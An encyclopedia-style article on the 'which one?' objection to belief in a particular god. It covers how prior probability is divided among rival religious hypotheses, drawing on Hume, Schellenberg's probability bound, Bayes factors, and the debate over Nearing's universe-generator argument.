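# The "Which One?" Objection to Belief in a Particular God: Rival Hypotheses and Divided Prior Probability

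## What the "which one?" objection says, and the probability it needs

The "which one?" objection is an argument in the philosophy of religion against belief in a particular god. People have worshipped a great many gods, and anyone can imagine more. Fully spelled out, the accounts of these gods conflict, so at most one of them is true. The probability that some god exists must therefore be divided among the candidates, and when there are many candidates and little reason to favor one over another, each gets a small share. The critic concludes that anyone who believes in one particular god believes something improbable.

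The objection can target two different claims. A *general hypothesis* leaves details open, such as "some god made the world". A *specific hypothesis* is one fully described version of the general one, such as "the triune God of Christianity made the world" (triune means one god in three persons). Believers usually hold both, and critics often attack both together, but an argument that undermines the specific claim may not undermine the general one.

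Jeanine Diller, in *Global and local atheisms* (2016), makes the corresponding distinction for atheism. Global atheism rejects all notions of God, while local atheism rejects only specific ones, and Diller thinks nobody has yet justified the global kind. Erik Wielenberg, in *Dawkins's Gambit, Hume's Aroma, and God's Simplicity* (2009), gives a case where the difference matters. The biologist Richard Dawkins argues that any designer of the universe would be at least as complex as the universe, and so at least as improbable. Wielenberg grants that this may work against a physical designer who happens to exist. But hardly any Jew, Christian or Muslim believes in such a being, and the argument does not apply to a non-physical god who exists necessarily.

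### "One fewer god"

Many people know the objection as a slogan. An atheist tells a believer that they are both atheists and says, "I just believe in one fewer god than you do." He adds that once she understands why she dismisses all the other possible gods, she will understand why he dismisses hers.

Stephen F. Roberts, an American software developer, wrote the line and put it under his posts to atheist discussion groups on Usenet, an early internet forum. *On this sad little quip* (Rauser, 2020) reproduces his account, in which he dates the line to late 1994 or early 1995. An opponent in an online debate had asked why he ignored the evidence for God, and Roberts asked in return why the opponent ignored the evidence for Shiva or Zeus. According to the quotation archive WIST (2014), the writer Sam Harris attributed the line to an Australian historian, Stephen Henry Roberts, in the *Los Angeles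 Times* in 2006 and has since corrected the mistake.

The idea is much older than the wording. In a speech that WIST dates to May 1949, the philosopher Bertrand Russell said that he could no more disprove the Homeric gods than the Christian one, and that he took the same position on both. Prayson Daniel (2014) notes in *Dissecting ‘One God Less’ Meme* that Dawkins repeated the idea in *A Devil's Chaplain*. Dawkins did so again in *The God Delusion* (2006), where he lists Zeus, Thor and several others and says that he goes "one god further". In *We confess that we are atheists*, Stephen Bullivant compares Dawkins with the second-century Christian Justin Martyr. Pagans called Christians atheists for denying the gods of Greece and Rome, and Justin accepted the charge for those gods but not for what he called the Most True God.

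Justin took the pagan gods to be demons while firmly believing in another god, so his rejection of them did not come from a general doubt about gods. A believer who rejects Zeus *because* she accepts the God of Abraham has a reason that cannot be turned against the God of Abraham, just as a person who is sure that one horse will win a race can conclude that the others will lose without doubting her own horse. For the slogan to succeed, the critic needs a reason for dismissing Zeus that also applies to the believer's own god.

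One way to read the "one god further" slogan is as an induction from a bad track record. *Truisms 4* (2009), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, argues that if people reject all gods but one with good reason, then by induction they should reject the last one too. A commenter answered that astronomers had rejected every earlier model of the solar system, which is no reason to reject the present one. The blogger replied that successive scientific models fit the evidence better and better, and that this has not happened with gods. *Atheism and the “One God Further” Objection*, on the Catholic site Word on Fire, also reads the slogan as an induction. It adds that the step from one god to none matters to atheists as much as to anyone, since if a difference of one were trivial, they might as well accept one more god. Rauser instead reads the slogan as a charge that believers are inconsistent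 because they dismiss other religions without examining them, and he replies that Roberts had not examined them either.

The argument from divided probability gives a different reason to doubt a particular god, one that does not depend on how earlier gods fared or how carefully anyone studied them. Every detailed candidate, including Zeus and the God of Abraham, has rivals and must share prior probability with them.

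### Hume's infant god

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a version of this objection in Part V of his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779. One speaker, Cleanthes, infers a god from the world as people infer a builder from a house, on the principle that like effects prove like causes. Philo, the sceptic, accepts the principle for the sake of argument and asks how much follows from it.

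Philo argues that Cleanthes can infer very little about the god who made the world. The cause should be in proportion to the effect, and the world is finite as far as we can observe, so Cleanthes cannot infer an infinite god. He cannot infer a perfect god either, because a fine ship may come from a dull carpenter who copied a design that others had improved over centuries of trial and error, and somebody may have botched many worlds before this one. He cannot even infer a single god, since many people join to build a ship or a city, and several gods might have combined to build a world. Philo compares this to seeing one pan of a pair of scales rise. We know that there is a weight in the other, hidden pan, but not whether it is one lump or a heap of small ones.

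The passage is best remembered for the candidates that come next. For all Cleanthes can tell, this world is the clumsy first attempt of an infant god who abandoned it in shame, the work of a minor god whose superiors laugh at it, or the product of an old, senile god who has since died, leaving it to run on by itself.

Cleanthes disowns all these suppositions, but he notes that every one of them still involves a designer, which he considers "a sufficient foundation for religion". Philo has already said that so "wild and unsettled" a theology is no better than none. So they hardly disagree about the specific hypotheses, at least as far as the evidence of nature goes, but they do disagree about whether the general hypothesis of a designer is worth having on its own.

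Philo also says that the many rival gods become candidates only once we suppose that the god's attributes are finite, as Cleanthes must, given his comparison with human builders. Someone who could prove a perfect god by pure reason, before looking at the world, would not face the objection. It applies to people who reach their god by weighing evidence, and the leading example in recent philosophy is Richard Swinburne, who defends theism with the mathematics of probability. M. C. Bradley (2002) makes Philo's objection in *The fine-tuning argument*, arguing that Swinburne's method cannot single out traditional theism from a vast number of competitors.

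### Sharing out the probability

Hume's candidates make a convenient toy example. Pretend that exactly five accounts of the world's origin are possible:

- *naturalism*, on which nothing exists beyond the natural world, and so no gods;
- *classical theism*, on which there is one god, all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good;
- an infant god, who made the world and abandoned it;
- an aged god, who made the world and then died;
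- a committee of gods.

These are *rivals*, meaning that at most one of them can be true. The list is also a *partition*, because it covers every possibility and so exactly one of them is true.

The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is its probability before one considers the evidence under discussion. In this example, naturalism has a prior of 60 percent and each of the four divine hypotheses has a prior of 10 percent. The figures are invented only to show how the probabilities combine.

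By the *addition rule*, the probability that one of several rivals is true is the sum of their separate probabilities, so "some god or gods made the world" has a prior of 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 percent. The rule also limits the rivals' probabilities. Raymond Bradley's *The Rivalry Between Religions* (2007) illustrates this with a horse race. If the evidence makes it 80 percent probable that one horse will win, it is 80 percent probable that all the others will lose, which leaves them 20 percent to share. The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg bases an argument on the sum of the rivals' probabilities.

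The simple addition rule holds only for rivals, so the critic has to show that the gods of different religions exclude one another. The theologian John Hick denied that they do. He compared religions to blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and quarrel over whether it is like a pillar or a snake. Bradley answers that an elephant is neither, so each man's account was false as well as incompatible with the rest. He thinks Judaism, Christianity and Islam also give incompatible accounts of the God of Abraham, because Christians identify this god with the Trinity, and Jews and Muslims cannot agree without giving up their own religion. That seems right about complete bodies of doctrine. But all three religions also claim that a single all-powerful creator exists, and they are not rivals on that claim, so the number of rivals a god has depends on how detailed its description is.

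Detail has a price of its own, which the *conjunction rule* states: a claim with added detail is never more probable than the claim without it. In symbols, where P(B | A) means the probability of B supposing that A is true,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), which is never more than P(A).

Suppose that if classical theism is true, there is a 40 percent chance that its god is triune. With a 10 percent prior for classical theism, the prior of "there is a perfect god, and that god is triune" is 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 percent. Adding another doctrine can lower this figure but cannot raise it. These probabilities must be compared on the same evidence, though. Later evidence might raise the triune version to 50 percent, far above classical theism's 10 percent prior, but classical theism would then also be at 50 percent or more.

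We can now add some evidence, such as the order of the world, with its regular laws and well-adapted animals. The *likelihood* of this evidence on a hypothesis is how probable such order would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose it is 30 percent on naturalism and 90 percent on each of the other four, numbers that Cleanthes in Hume's *Dialogues* would accept and Philo would dispute. The *posterior probability* of a hypothesis is how probable it is given the evidence. We find it by multiplying the hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of these products for all five hypotheses, here 0.54.

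| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalism | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1/3 |
| Classical theism | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Infant god | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Aged god, since dead | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Committee of gods | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1/6 |

To compare just two hypotheses there is a shorter way, *Bayes's rule* in its odds form:

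posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The *Bayes factor* is the likelihood of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its likelihood on the other. The prior odds of classical theism to naturalism are 1 to 6. Multiplying them by the Bayes factor, 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3, gives posterior odds of 3 to 6, or 1 to 2, as in the table.

After the evidence, naturalism is twice as probable as any one of the divine hypotheses and half as probable as all of them together. On these numbers, a critic is right that each particular god is improbable, and Cleanthes is right that there was probably a designer. Adding more gods does not by itself change their combined probability. If forty gods share the original 40 percent, each starts at 1 percent instead of 10, which is called *dilution*, but the probability that some god exists still starts at 40 percent.

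So far, however, no rule requires the total to be 40 percent or the gods to share it equally. Christian Cadre's *Why Christian Theism Is Almost Certainly True* (2017) quotes an argument by Cale Nearing in order to answer it. Nearing imagines an observer called Sue who has no evidence yet and must weigh all the options impartially. He holds that her prior for theism "depends essentially on how many other mutually exclusive hypotheses Sue is considering". This relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The probabilities it gives change with how one lists the possibilities. An objector who wants to challenge the general hypothesis as well as the specific ones has to defend some such rule for setting priors, because the addition rule alone is not enough.

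### The other "many gods" objection

The better-known many gods objection to Pascal's wager also appeals to the number of possible gods. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal proposed that belief in God is the best bet, whatever the evidence. As Craig Duncan reconstructs the argument in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, the prize is infinite, so the expected value of believing (each payoff multiplied by its probability, then added up) is also infinite if God's existence has any probability above zero. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way. A god who saves only Muslims gives Islam an infinite expected value too, however improbable he is. Because this objection is about which belief is the best bet, its ambitious form needs only rivals whose probability is not zero. The "which one?" objection is about which belief is probable, and a rival with a negligible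 share of the probability barely lowers the probability of the others. The two objections are closer in Duncan's repair of the many gods objection, which replaces the infinite prize with an arbitrarily large finite one. The choice between Christianity and unbelief then depends, for practical purposes, on whether a god who favours Christians is more probable than a god who favours sceptics.

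## How many rivals together outweigh one belief

The addition rule limits how probable a belief can be when it has many rivals. Schellenberg (1997), in *Pluralism and Probability*, used that limit to argue against religious belief. He wrote that philosophers had already drawn several arguments from the diversity of religions, but that this one seemed "largely to have escaped notice". It applies to any religious claim detailed enough to have rivals. Even if such a claim is more probable than each of its rivals, it can still be probably false.

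### Adding up the alternatives

To deny a claim is to hold that one of its alternatives is true. The alternatives are the different ways the claim could be false, no two of which can be true together. "There is a triune God" could be false because God is a single person, as Jews and Muslims believe, because reality is undivided and has no personal creator, as many Hindu scriptures teach, or because naturalism is true. Joining all the alternatives with "or" gives a *disjunction*, a statement that is true when any one of its parts is. If the list is complete, the disjunction is true exactly when the original claim is false, so its probability equals the probability that the claim is false.

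By the addition rule, the probability that a religious claim is false is the sum of the probabilities of everything that could be true instead.

*Swinburne on credal belief* (Maitzen 1991) gives an example in which someone assigns five competing creeds probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The first creed is 1.5 times as probable as either of its closest rivals, but the other four add up to 0.6, twice its probability. The remaining 0.1 covers the possibility that all five are false, so the first creed has a 70 percent chance of being false.

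Those four creeds together outweigh the favourite even without the remaining 0.1, and further alternatives could only add to the total against it. So Schellenberg does not need to list every possible god, which nobody could do, or estimate a probability for each god that anyone might imagine. A few well-known religions are enough if their probabilities add up to more than that of the belief in question.

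He does need the listed alternatives to be incompatible with one another as well as with the belief. If the list contained "God is a single person", "Judaism is true" and "Islam is true", adding their probabilities would count Judaism and Islam twice, because the first alternative includes both, and the total would be too high.

### The condition and the bound

The example so far has used exact probabilities, which few believers could supply. Schellenberg uses only comparisons. He begins with someone who thinks that several alternatives are each as probable as her own religion. If there are two, then her religion and its two rivals have equal probabilities that add up to at most 1, so her religion's probability is at most a third.

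He concedes that most believers would reject that starting point, because they think their own religion more probable than any other. His more general condition, which Alvin Plantinga quotes in *A Probabilistic Defeater?*, covers their case. A religious belief is improbable if it is *n* times as probable as each of its alternatives and there are more than *n* of them. If the alternatives differ in probability, their average can be used.

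The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that there are *n* rivals with an average probability of *a*, and that the belief is *k* times as probable as that average. The belief then has probability *k* × *a*, and the rivals together have *n* × *a*. At most one of all these claims is true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

(*k* × *a*) + (*n* × *a*) ≤ 1, and therefore *a* ≤ 1/(*k* + *n*).

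Multiplying both sides by *k* gives an upper bound on the belief:

P(belief) ≤ *k*/(*k* + *n*).

Whenever *n* is greater than *k*, this fraction is below one half, and the belief is more likely to be false than true. Someone who thinks her religion twice as probable as each of three rivals can give it a probability of at most 2/5, or 40 percent. Someone who thinks hers ten times as probable as each of nine rivals can give it at most 10/19, or about 53 percent, which is still much less confidence than a creed expresses.

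The table gives the highest probability a belief can have for various numbers of rivals.

| Belief's advantage over the average rival | 3 rivals | 9 rivals | 20 rivals | 40 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally probable (*k* = 1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Twice as probable | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 5 times | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 times | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 40 times | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

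To be highly confident in her religion, a believer must think it far more probable than the average rival. If it has nine rivals and she is 90 percent sure of it, she must think it at least 81 times as probable as the average one.

These figures are upper limits, which a belief reaches only if the listed claims cover every possibility. Suppose the believer with nine religious rivals left out naturalism, to which she would give 20 percent. Her religion and its nine rivals then share the other 80 percent, and her religion gets 10/19 of that, about 42 percent. Its probability is now below one half, even though she still considers it ten times as probable as each religious rival.

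The bound also depends on a limit to how much more probable the believer takes her religion to be than each rival. If she says only that it is *at least* twice as probable as each of three others, no bound follows, because it might be fifty times as probable. The critic needs her to agree that it is *at most* about twice as probable, which a confident believer will resist.

Listing more gods does little to help the critic if those gods are invented and have almost no probability. They raise *n*, but they also lower the rivals' average probability, which raises *k*. Suppose a religion has a probability of 50 percent and two rivals have 10 percent each. Then *k* is 5, *n* is 2, and the bound is about 71 percent. If we add 98 fanciful gods with a combined probability of 0.2 percent, *n* rises to 100, but *k* rises to nearly 250, and the bound stays at about 71 percent. Because the bound depends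 on the rivals' combined probability, Schellenberg's argument has force only where a fair number of them deserve to be taken seriously.

### Believers without numbers

Hardly anyone comes to a religion by assigning it a probability and comparing it with others, but the argument is about whether a belief is probable, which does not depend on how the believer reached it. As Schellenberg words it, the argument also requires very little arithmetic. He suggests that on reflection it might seem "intuitively obvious or at any rate very likely" to a Christian that her religion's advantage is too small to outweigh all the alternatives together.

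A related complaint is that such estimates are too vague to compute with. Vagueness matters much less for a comparison than for a sum. If a believer can say only that her religion is between two and five times as probable as each of the other serious candidates, and there are at least ten of them, the probability of her religion is at most one third anywhere in that range. Vagueness makes the argument inconclusive only when her estimate runs from below the number of rivals to above it, for instance when she puts the advantage between five and fifty and there are ten rivals.

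Pew Research Center (2025) provides rough evidence of how people regard other religions. In its May 2025 survey of US adults, 48 percent said that many religions may be true, and 26 percent said that only one is. The larger group does not seem to dismiss the chance that another religion is true as negligible. But some of them may think, as Hick did, that several religions could be true together, and the addition rule does not apply to that view.

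Plantinga objects that a probability always depends on some body of evidence, and asks which one Schellenberg has in mind. That question is related to the charge that the argument would undermine too many ordinary beliefs.

### Believing what is probably false

Even if a religion is improbable, it takes a further step to conclude that one should not believe it, and Swinburne does not accept that step for creeds. According to Maitzen, Swinburne holds that believing a creed requires only thinking it more probable than each rival creed, even if one thinks it less probable than all the rivals combined. He would therefore count the person in the five-creed example as believing the favourite, though that person gives it a probability of only 30 percent.

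Maitzen finds this implausible. He thinks someone who gives a claim a probability of 30 percent should say that she has a hunch, or that she would bet on it if she had to bet on something. To believe a creed, he argues, one must consider the whole of it more probable than not. The conjunction rule makes that a demanding standard for a creed with many doctrines.

Some recent epistemologists have adopted something like Swinburne's view for belief in general. In *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, Jovićević (2025) develops a formal version, on which a belief is a best guess at the answer to a particular question. He imagines someone drawing a marble at random from an urn of 100, of which 45 are blue, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. If asked what colour it is, we may reasonably say we think it is blue. If asked whether it is blue or not, we should say we think it is not, even though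 the evidence is the same. *Strong belief is ordinary* replies that even if the English word "belief" often refers to something this weak, the stronger notion that epistemologists use is an ordinary one too.

A believer who takes the weaker notion can grant Schellenberg's arithmetic and keep her religion as her best guess among religions. But as with the urn, a Christian who answers "Christianity" when asked which religion is true must also admit that Christianity is probably false. Few people who recite a creed would be content with that, and Schellenberg's argument is a serious threat to the rest.

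### Lowering the rivals instead

The strongest reply accepts the addition rule but uses it to argue in the opposite direction. Suppose a believer is 60 percent confident in her own religion and 30 percent confident in each of three rivals. Her figures add up to 150 percent, so she has to lower at least one of them, but the rule does not determine which.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, studies how to correct such figures while changing them as little as possible. The result depends on how one measures the change. Under one standard measure, the same amount is subtracted from every figure, which leaves her religion at 47.5 percent and each rival at 17.5. Under another, all the figures shrink in proportion, which leaves her religion at 40 percent and each rival at 20. Both methods put her religion below one half, but only the second preserves her judgement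 that it is twice as probable as each rival, so its 40 percent is exactly the bound for *k* = 2 and *n* = 3.

But she could also reach a total of 100 percent by keeping her own religion at 60 and cutting each rival to a little over 13. This is a larger change by either measure, but a small change is not always the right one. She may have good reason to trust her figure for her own religion more than the other three, just as a witness who saw which of ten suspects broke a window has good reason not to divide her confidence among them.

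The believer has revised the comparison. She now takes her religion to be four and a half times as probable as each rival, instead of twice as probable, which is enough to escape the condition. The dispute is therefore about what entitles her to the higher ratio. The witness is entitled to hers because she saw the window break. If the believer lowers the rivals' probabilities *because* she believes her own religion, she has no such support and is only protecting a probability that the rivals gave her reason to doubt.

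Schellenberg returned to this reply in *Religious Diversity and Religious Skepticism* (2013), where he argues for doubt about detailed religious claims rather than for their improbability. He imagines a Christian who senses God's presence so strongly when she reads the Bible that she cannot help believing, and who infers that every alternative is false. He has three things to say to her:

- She probably knows far less about what it is like to live inside other religions than inside her own. If private experience counts in favour of her religion, she should find out what private experience offers the others.
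- That she cannot help believing is a respectable defence only after she has looked carefully at what tells against the belief, including the other religions.
- Religious belief feels like contact with reality and is bound up with people's identity and sense of meaning. This gives a believer a strong motive to keep it, and so a reason to check whether she has dismissed the alternatives too quickly.

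These are good reasons for her not to dismiss the other religions, but weaker reasons to think that her own is probably false. If she knows little about Buddhism from the inside, she does not know whether it is much less probable than Christianity or nearly as probable. This uncertainty fits the doubt Schellenberg recommends in 2013 better than the improbability he argued for in 1997.

To show that the ratio is small, a critic needs some reason to treat the religions as roughly equal, and the most popular one comes from the study of disagreement. Benton, in *Disagreement and Religion*, illustrates it with two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates a share of $43 and the other $48. If they are equally good at arithmetic and equally sober, neither can reasonably insist that the other made the mistake, and both should become less confident. Ruhmkorff, in *The Equal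 Weight argument against religious exclusivism*, applies the principle to religion. Every major faith has informed and thoughtful followers, and if each of their opinions deserves as much weight as one's own, one should give the major religions equal probabilities. In Schellenberg's terms *k* is then 1, and with four rivals no religion gets more than 20 percent.

Ruhmkorff himself thinks this argument undermines itself. Thoughtful people also disagree about whether to give opposing views equal weight, so anyone who follows that principle has to become less confident in it. Its defenders can exempt disagreements about disagreement from it, as the philosopher Adam Elga does, but Ruhmkorff thinks both exclusivists, who hold that only their own religion is right, and their pluralist critics are better off rejecting the principle.

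King, in *Religious Skepticism and Higher-Order Evidence*, doubts that the principle often applies to religion. He describes a Catholic seminarian, James, and his friend Ashoka, who is training as a Buddhist priest. They have patiently explained their arguments to each other, but each has had religious experiences that the other has not, and they rely on testimony from different traditions. Unlike the two friends with the restaurant bill, they have different evidence, and neither can easily tell how reliably the other judges. So James has no good reason to regard Ashoka as his exact equal on the question.

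This weakens the case for setting *k* at 1, but it does not give James a higher number. King points out that denying that someone is your equal does not make him your inferior. He also explains that many philosophers reject the argument "I am right, so the other person must have misjudged the evidence" because it assumes the point in dispute. To think his religion more probable than not against nine serious rivals, James needs grounds for thinking it more than nine times as probable as they are on average. The difference between his evidence and Ashoka's does not by itself provide those grounds.

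## When rival gods are supported by the same evidence

Evidence cannot change how two rival gods compare if both make it equally probable. Defenders of belief in God have offered plenty of evidence, such as the existence of the universe, its regular laws and its ability to support life. But many other gods could have made an orderly universe with living things in it, so this evidence may not give a believer like James the higher ratio he needs.

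### Why the ratio stays the same

By Bayes's rule, the posterior odds of two rivals are their prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. If both rivals make the evidence equally probable, the Bayes factor is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, likelihood ratios (another name for Bayes factors) "carry the full import of the evidence", so the evidence cannot favour one rival in any other way.

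The result extends to a whole family of rivals, such as all the possible gods. If every member makes the evidence equally probable, all the ratios within the family stay the same, and so each member keeps the same share of the family's probability after the evidence E:

P(member | E) = (member's share of the family's prior) × P(family | E).

The combined probability of the rival gods cannot exceed 1. If one god starts with a tenth of that combined probability, evidence that supports them all equally can never raise it above 10 percent, however strong the evidence is.

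Under this result, a god that starts out three times as probable as a rival stays three times as probable, so the rivals need not be equally probable. The result also does not apply every time two parties can explain the same facts. The Christian blogger Don McIntosh points out in *Why Christian Theism Is Still Almost Certainly True* (Christian CADRE, 2017) that juries reach verdicts even though the prosecution and the defence explain the same facts. Juries can do so because the facts are often much more probable on one side's story than on the other's.

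### Ten gods and two twins

Suppose that ten gods are possible and that they equally share a total prior probability of 0.1. The evidence is an orderly universe, which has a probability of 0.5 if any one of the gods exists and 0.005 if there is no god.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each god | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.092 |
| All ten gods together | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.917 |
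| No god | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.0045 | 0.083 |

Dividing each product by 0.0545, the sum of the last two, gives the posteriors. The evidence raises the probability that some god exists from 10 percent to about 92 percent, but no particular god has a probability above about 9 percent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the family above 99.9 percent and each god to just under 10 percent. If a hundred gods had shared the original prior instead of ten, the family would still have reached 92 percent, but each god would have been below 1 percent.

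A believer in one of the ten can truthfully say that the order of the universe supports her god, since it has made that god about nine times as probable as before. Believers in the other nine can say the same. Her god is now slightly more probable than no god at all, but it still very probably does not exist. Paul Draper (2008), in *Collins' Case for Cosmic Design*, raises this possibility in reply to the philosopher Robin Collins, who argues for theism from the fine-tuning of the universe, meaning that life could not exist if certain physical quantities were slightly different. Draper argues that theism could be many times more probable than naturalism while both were improbable, because they are not the only options.

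Detectives can run into the same problem. Suppose a burglar left blood at a house in a town of 1,000 people, each of whom is equally likely to be the culprit. A standard DNA test matches a pair of identical twins and would match anyone else by chance only one time in a million. Before the test, the probability that one of the twins did it was 0.2 percent. Afterwards it is above 99.9 percent, but the probability for each twin is only about 50 percent.

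The jury can be sure that one of the twins is guilty and still have no good reason to convict either. A more precise test of the same kind would make it even more certain that one of them is guilty, but would leave each twin's probability of guilt at 50 percent. If one twin's criminal record had made him three times as likely as his brother to be guilty before the test, his probability would now be about 75 percent and his brother's about 25 percent. To change that ratio, the police need evidence that is more probable if one twin is guilty than if the other is, such as a film of one of them in another city that night.

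### Nearing's universe generators

The ten gods did well as a group because the evidence was a hundred times more probable if some god existed than if none did. Cale Nearing, the statistician who invented the impartial observer Sue, tries to remove that advantage. McIntosh quotes Nearing's argument at length on Christian Cadre. In it, E is all the evidence and L is the probability of E if theism is true. Nearing says only that L lies between 0 and 1.

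He then sets three rivals beside theism, called A1, A2 and A3. Each is a random universe generator, a thing that has no mind, could not have failed to exist, and produces universes by chance. Their descriptions include the probability that they would produce a universe in which Sue observes E:

- A1: L + (1 − L)/2
- A2: L + (1 − L)/4
- A3: L + (1 − L)/8

If L is 0.6, the evidence has a probability of 0.8 on A1, 0.7 on A2 and 0.65 on A3. The evidence is more probable on all three generators than on theism, whatever L is.

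Nearing thinks that Sue should give the four hypotheses equal priors of 1/4. In the calculation of theism's posterior these quarters cancel, which leaves L divided by the sum of the four likelihoods. That sum is 4L + (7/8)(1 − L), because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. So

P(theism | E) = L ÷ [4L + (7/8)(1 − L)].

Multiplying the top and bottom by 8 gives 8L ÷ (25L + 7), and dividing both by L gives Nearing's result:

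P(theism | E) = 8 ÷ (25 + 7/L).

Since L is less than 1, 7/L is more than 7, so the denominator is more than 32 and theism's probability is below 1/4. Nearing also reserves some probability for hypotheses that Sue has not thought of. McIntosh leaves this out for simplicity, but including it would lower theism's probability further.

In Nearing's argument, unlike the ten-gods example, the rivals to theism are not gods, so they reduce the probability that any god exists and not only the probability of a particular one. A commenter suggested dividing theism into Yahweh, Baal and Thor to even up the numbers. Nearing replied that this would hurt theism more, because by "theism" he means the perfect being of classical theism, which would not exist if Baal or Thor filled its role.

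### Which assumptions produce the result

We can separate the effect of the equal priors from that of the generators' better fit to the evidence by comparing Nearing's figures with those for generators that make the evidence exactly as probable as theism does.

| L | Theism's posterior, Nearing's generators | Theism's posterior, equal likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 25% |
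| 0.1 | 8% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 25% |

The last column follows from the fixed ratio. When the likelihoods are equal, theism's probability doesn't change. So the 25 percent limit comes entirely from giving theism the same prior as each of three rivals. With 99 generators the limit would be 1 percent, and Nearing says in the comments that he could have used as many as he wanted.

The generators' better fit with the evidence explains the rest of the fall. It has little effect if theism already makes the evidence very probable, but a large one otherwise. When L is 0.01, the evidence is about fifty times as probable on A1 as on theism.

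The formula applies to any evidence. In *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, Miles Donahue (2024) considers what we should conclude if the stars rearranged themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, a statement of Christian belief. He thinks we would surely be rational to infer that God exists. But someone could still describe three mindless generators that make such a sky more probable than theism does, and with equal priors the probability of theism would still be below 25 percent. If no possible evidence could raise it above that figure, then the evidence does not explain why it is so low.

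In his second reply, McIntosh similarly complains that Nearing wrote the likelihoods into the rival hypotheses instead of working them out from cosmology, consciousness or the reports of Jesus's resurrection. Nearing called this a straw man. Nearing is entitled to a hypothesis that states its own likelihoods, as "this coin lands heads 70 percent of the time" does, but the prior he gives it is a problem.

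Nearing defends the equal priors in two ways, besides saying that Sue is unbiased. First, he argues that theism and each generator involve one entity, so they are equally simple. But this ignores how much each hypothesis says about its entity. Second, he appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a complete description of something. He argues that no finite program could fully specify either theism or A1, so both are infinitely complex and must have equal priors. That does not follow. The usual way of turning this complexity into a prior is to halve the prior for every extra binary digit in the program, so an infinitely complex hypothesis gets a prior of zero. Theism and the generators would then all start at zero, not 1/4, and no evidence could raise any of them.

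### Why a tailored rival should start lower

A hypothesis is *tailored* to the data if someone chose its details to match facts already known. In *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design*, Robin Collins (2008) imagines rolling a die twenty times and getting an apparently random sequence. The probability of getting exactly that sequence by chance is about 1 in 3.66 million billion. He then invents a demon who loves that sequence and wanted it to come up. On the demon hypothesis the sequence was certain, so the Bayes factor in the demon's favour is about 3.66 million billion, but nobody would take the rolls as evidence of a demon.

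This is because anyone who allowed for sequence-loving demons before the rolls would have had to allow for one for each of the 3.66 million billion possible sequences, with no reason to expect one rather than another. The demon who loves the sequence that came up therefore gets 1/3.66 million billion of the total prior for such demons, which exactly cancels the Bayes factor. If the odds against there being any such demon were a million to one before the rolls, they are still a million to one afterwards.

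Tailoring can never do better than this. Let S be a detailed version of a general hypothesis H. Whenever S and E are both true, H and E are both true as well, so by the conjunction rule

P(S) × P(E | S) ≤ P(H) × P(E | H).

The products of the rival hypotheses' priors and likelihoods determine their posteriors. Adding detail to a hypothesis may raise its likelihood, but its prior falls by at least enough to offset the gain.

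Nearing's generators are detailed versions of the general hypothesis that some mindless generator made the universe. Suppose Sue could find any one of 100 bodies of evidence, and for each there is one possible generator that would be certain to produce it. She gives theism a prior of 50 percent and divides the other 50 equally among the generators, so each gets half a percent. She then observes E, which has a likelihood of 0.5 on theism. This rules out 99 of the generators, and the probability of theism rises to 98 percent. If the likelihood of E on theism were only 0.01, theism would stay at 50 percent, because E would be no more probable on theism than on the general hypothesis of a mindless generator.

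Sue could instead give theism the same prior as *each* generator, as Nearing does, and theism would then end at 33 percent when its likelihood is 0.5. But she would have been 99 percent sure, before seeing any evidence, that a mindless generator made the universe. This is hard to see in Nearing's list because it includes only generators that suit the evidence we have. Someone who did not yet know the evidence would have had no reason to pick those three. Nearing can still say that Sue should give each generator as much prior as theism, but then he needs to defend a much more one-sided starting point than 3 to 1.

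### Whether theism is tailored too

Nearing agrees that his generators are ad hoc, meaning made up to suit the purpose, but says that theism is ad hoc "in *exactly* the same way". All four hypotheses explain what we already know, and none leads us to expect anything new. He argues that if this is a reason to lower the generators' priors, it is also a reason to lower theism's.

McIntosh partly concedes this. He quotes the theologian Wilko van Holten, who accepts that theism explains only in retrospect but adds that Darwin probably also designed his theory with the known facts in mind. He also quotes Swinburne, who says that Bayes's theorem applies in the same way whether someone observes the evidence before or after formulating the hypothesis. Swinburne says that people in the late seventeenth century had good reason to think Newton's theory of motion highly probable, although it made no predictions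 they could test straight away.

Swinburne is right about the theorem, but the order of events can still be evidence about the prior. In a second version of Collins's story, occultists announce before the rolls that a demon called Goodal has revealed her favourite sequence to them, and then that sequence comes up. Here the rolls do support the demon hypothesis, because the occultists could not have copied the sequence from the result. So Collins counts a hypothesis as legitimate if there are reasons to believe it apart from the evidence in question. He points out that people believed in God long before anyone knew about fine-tuning.

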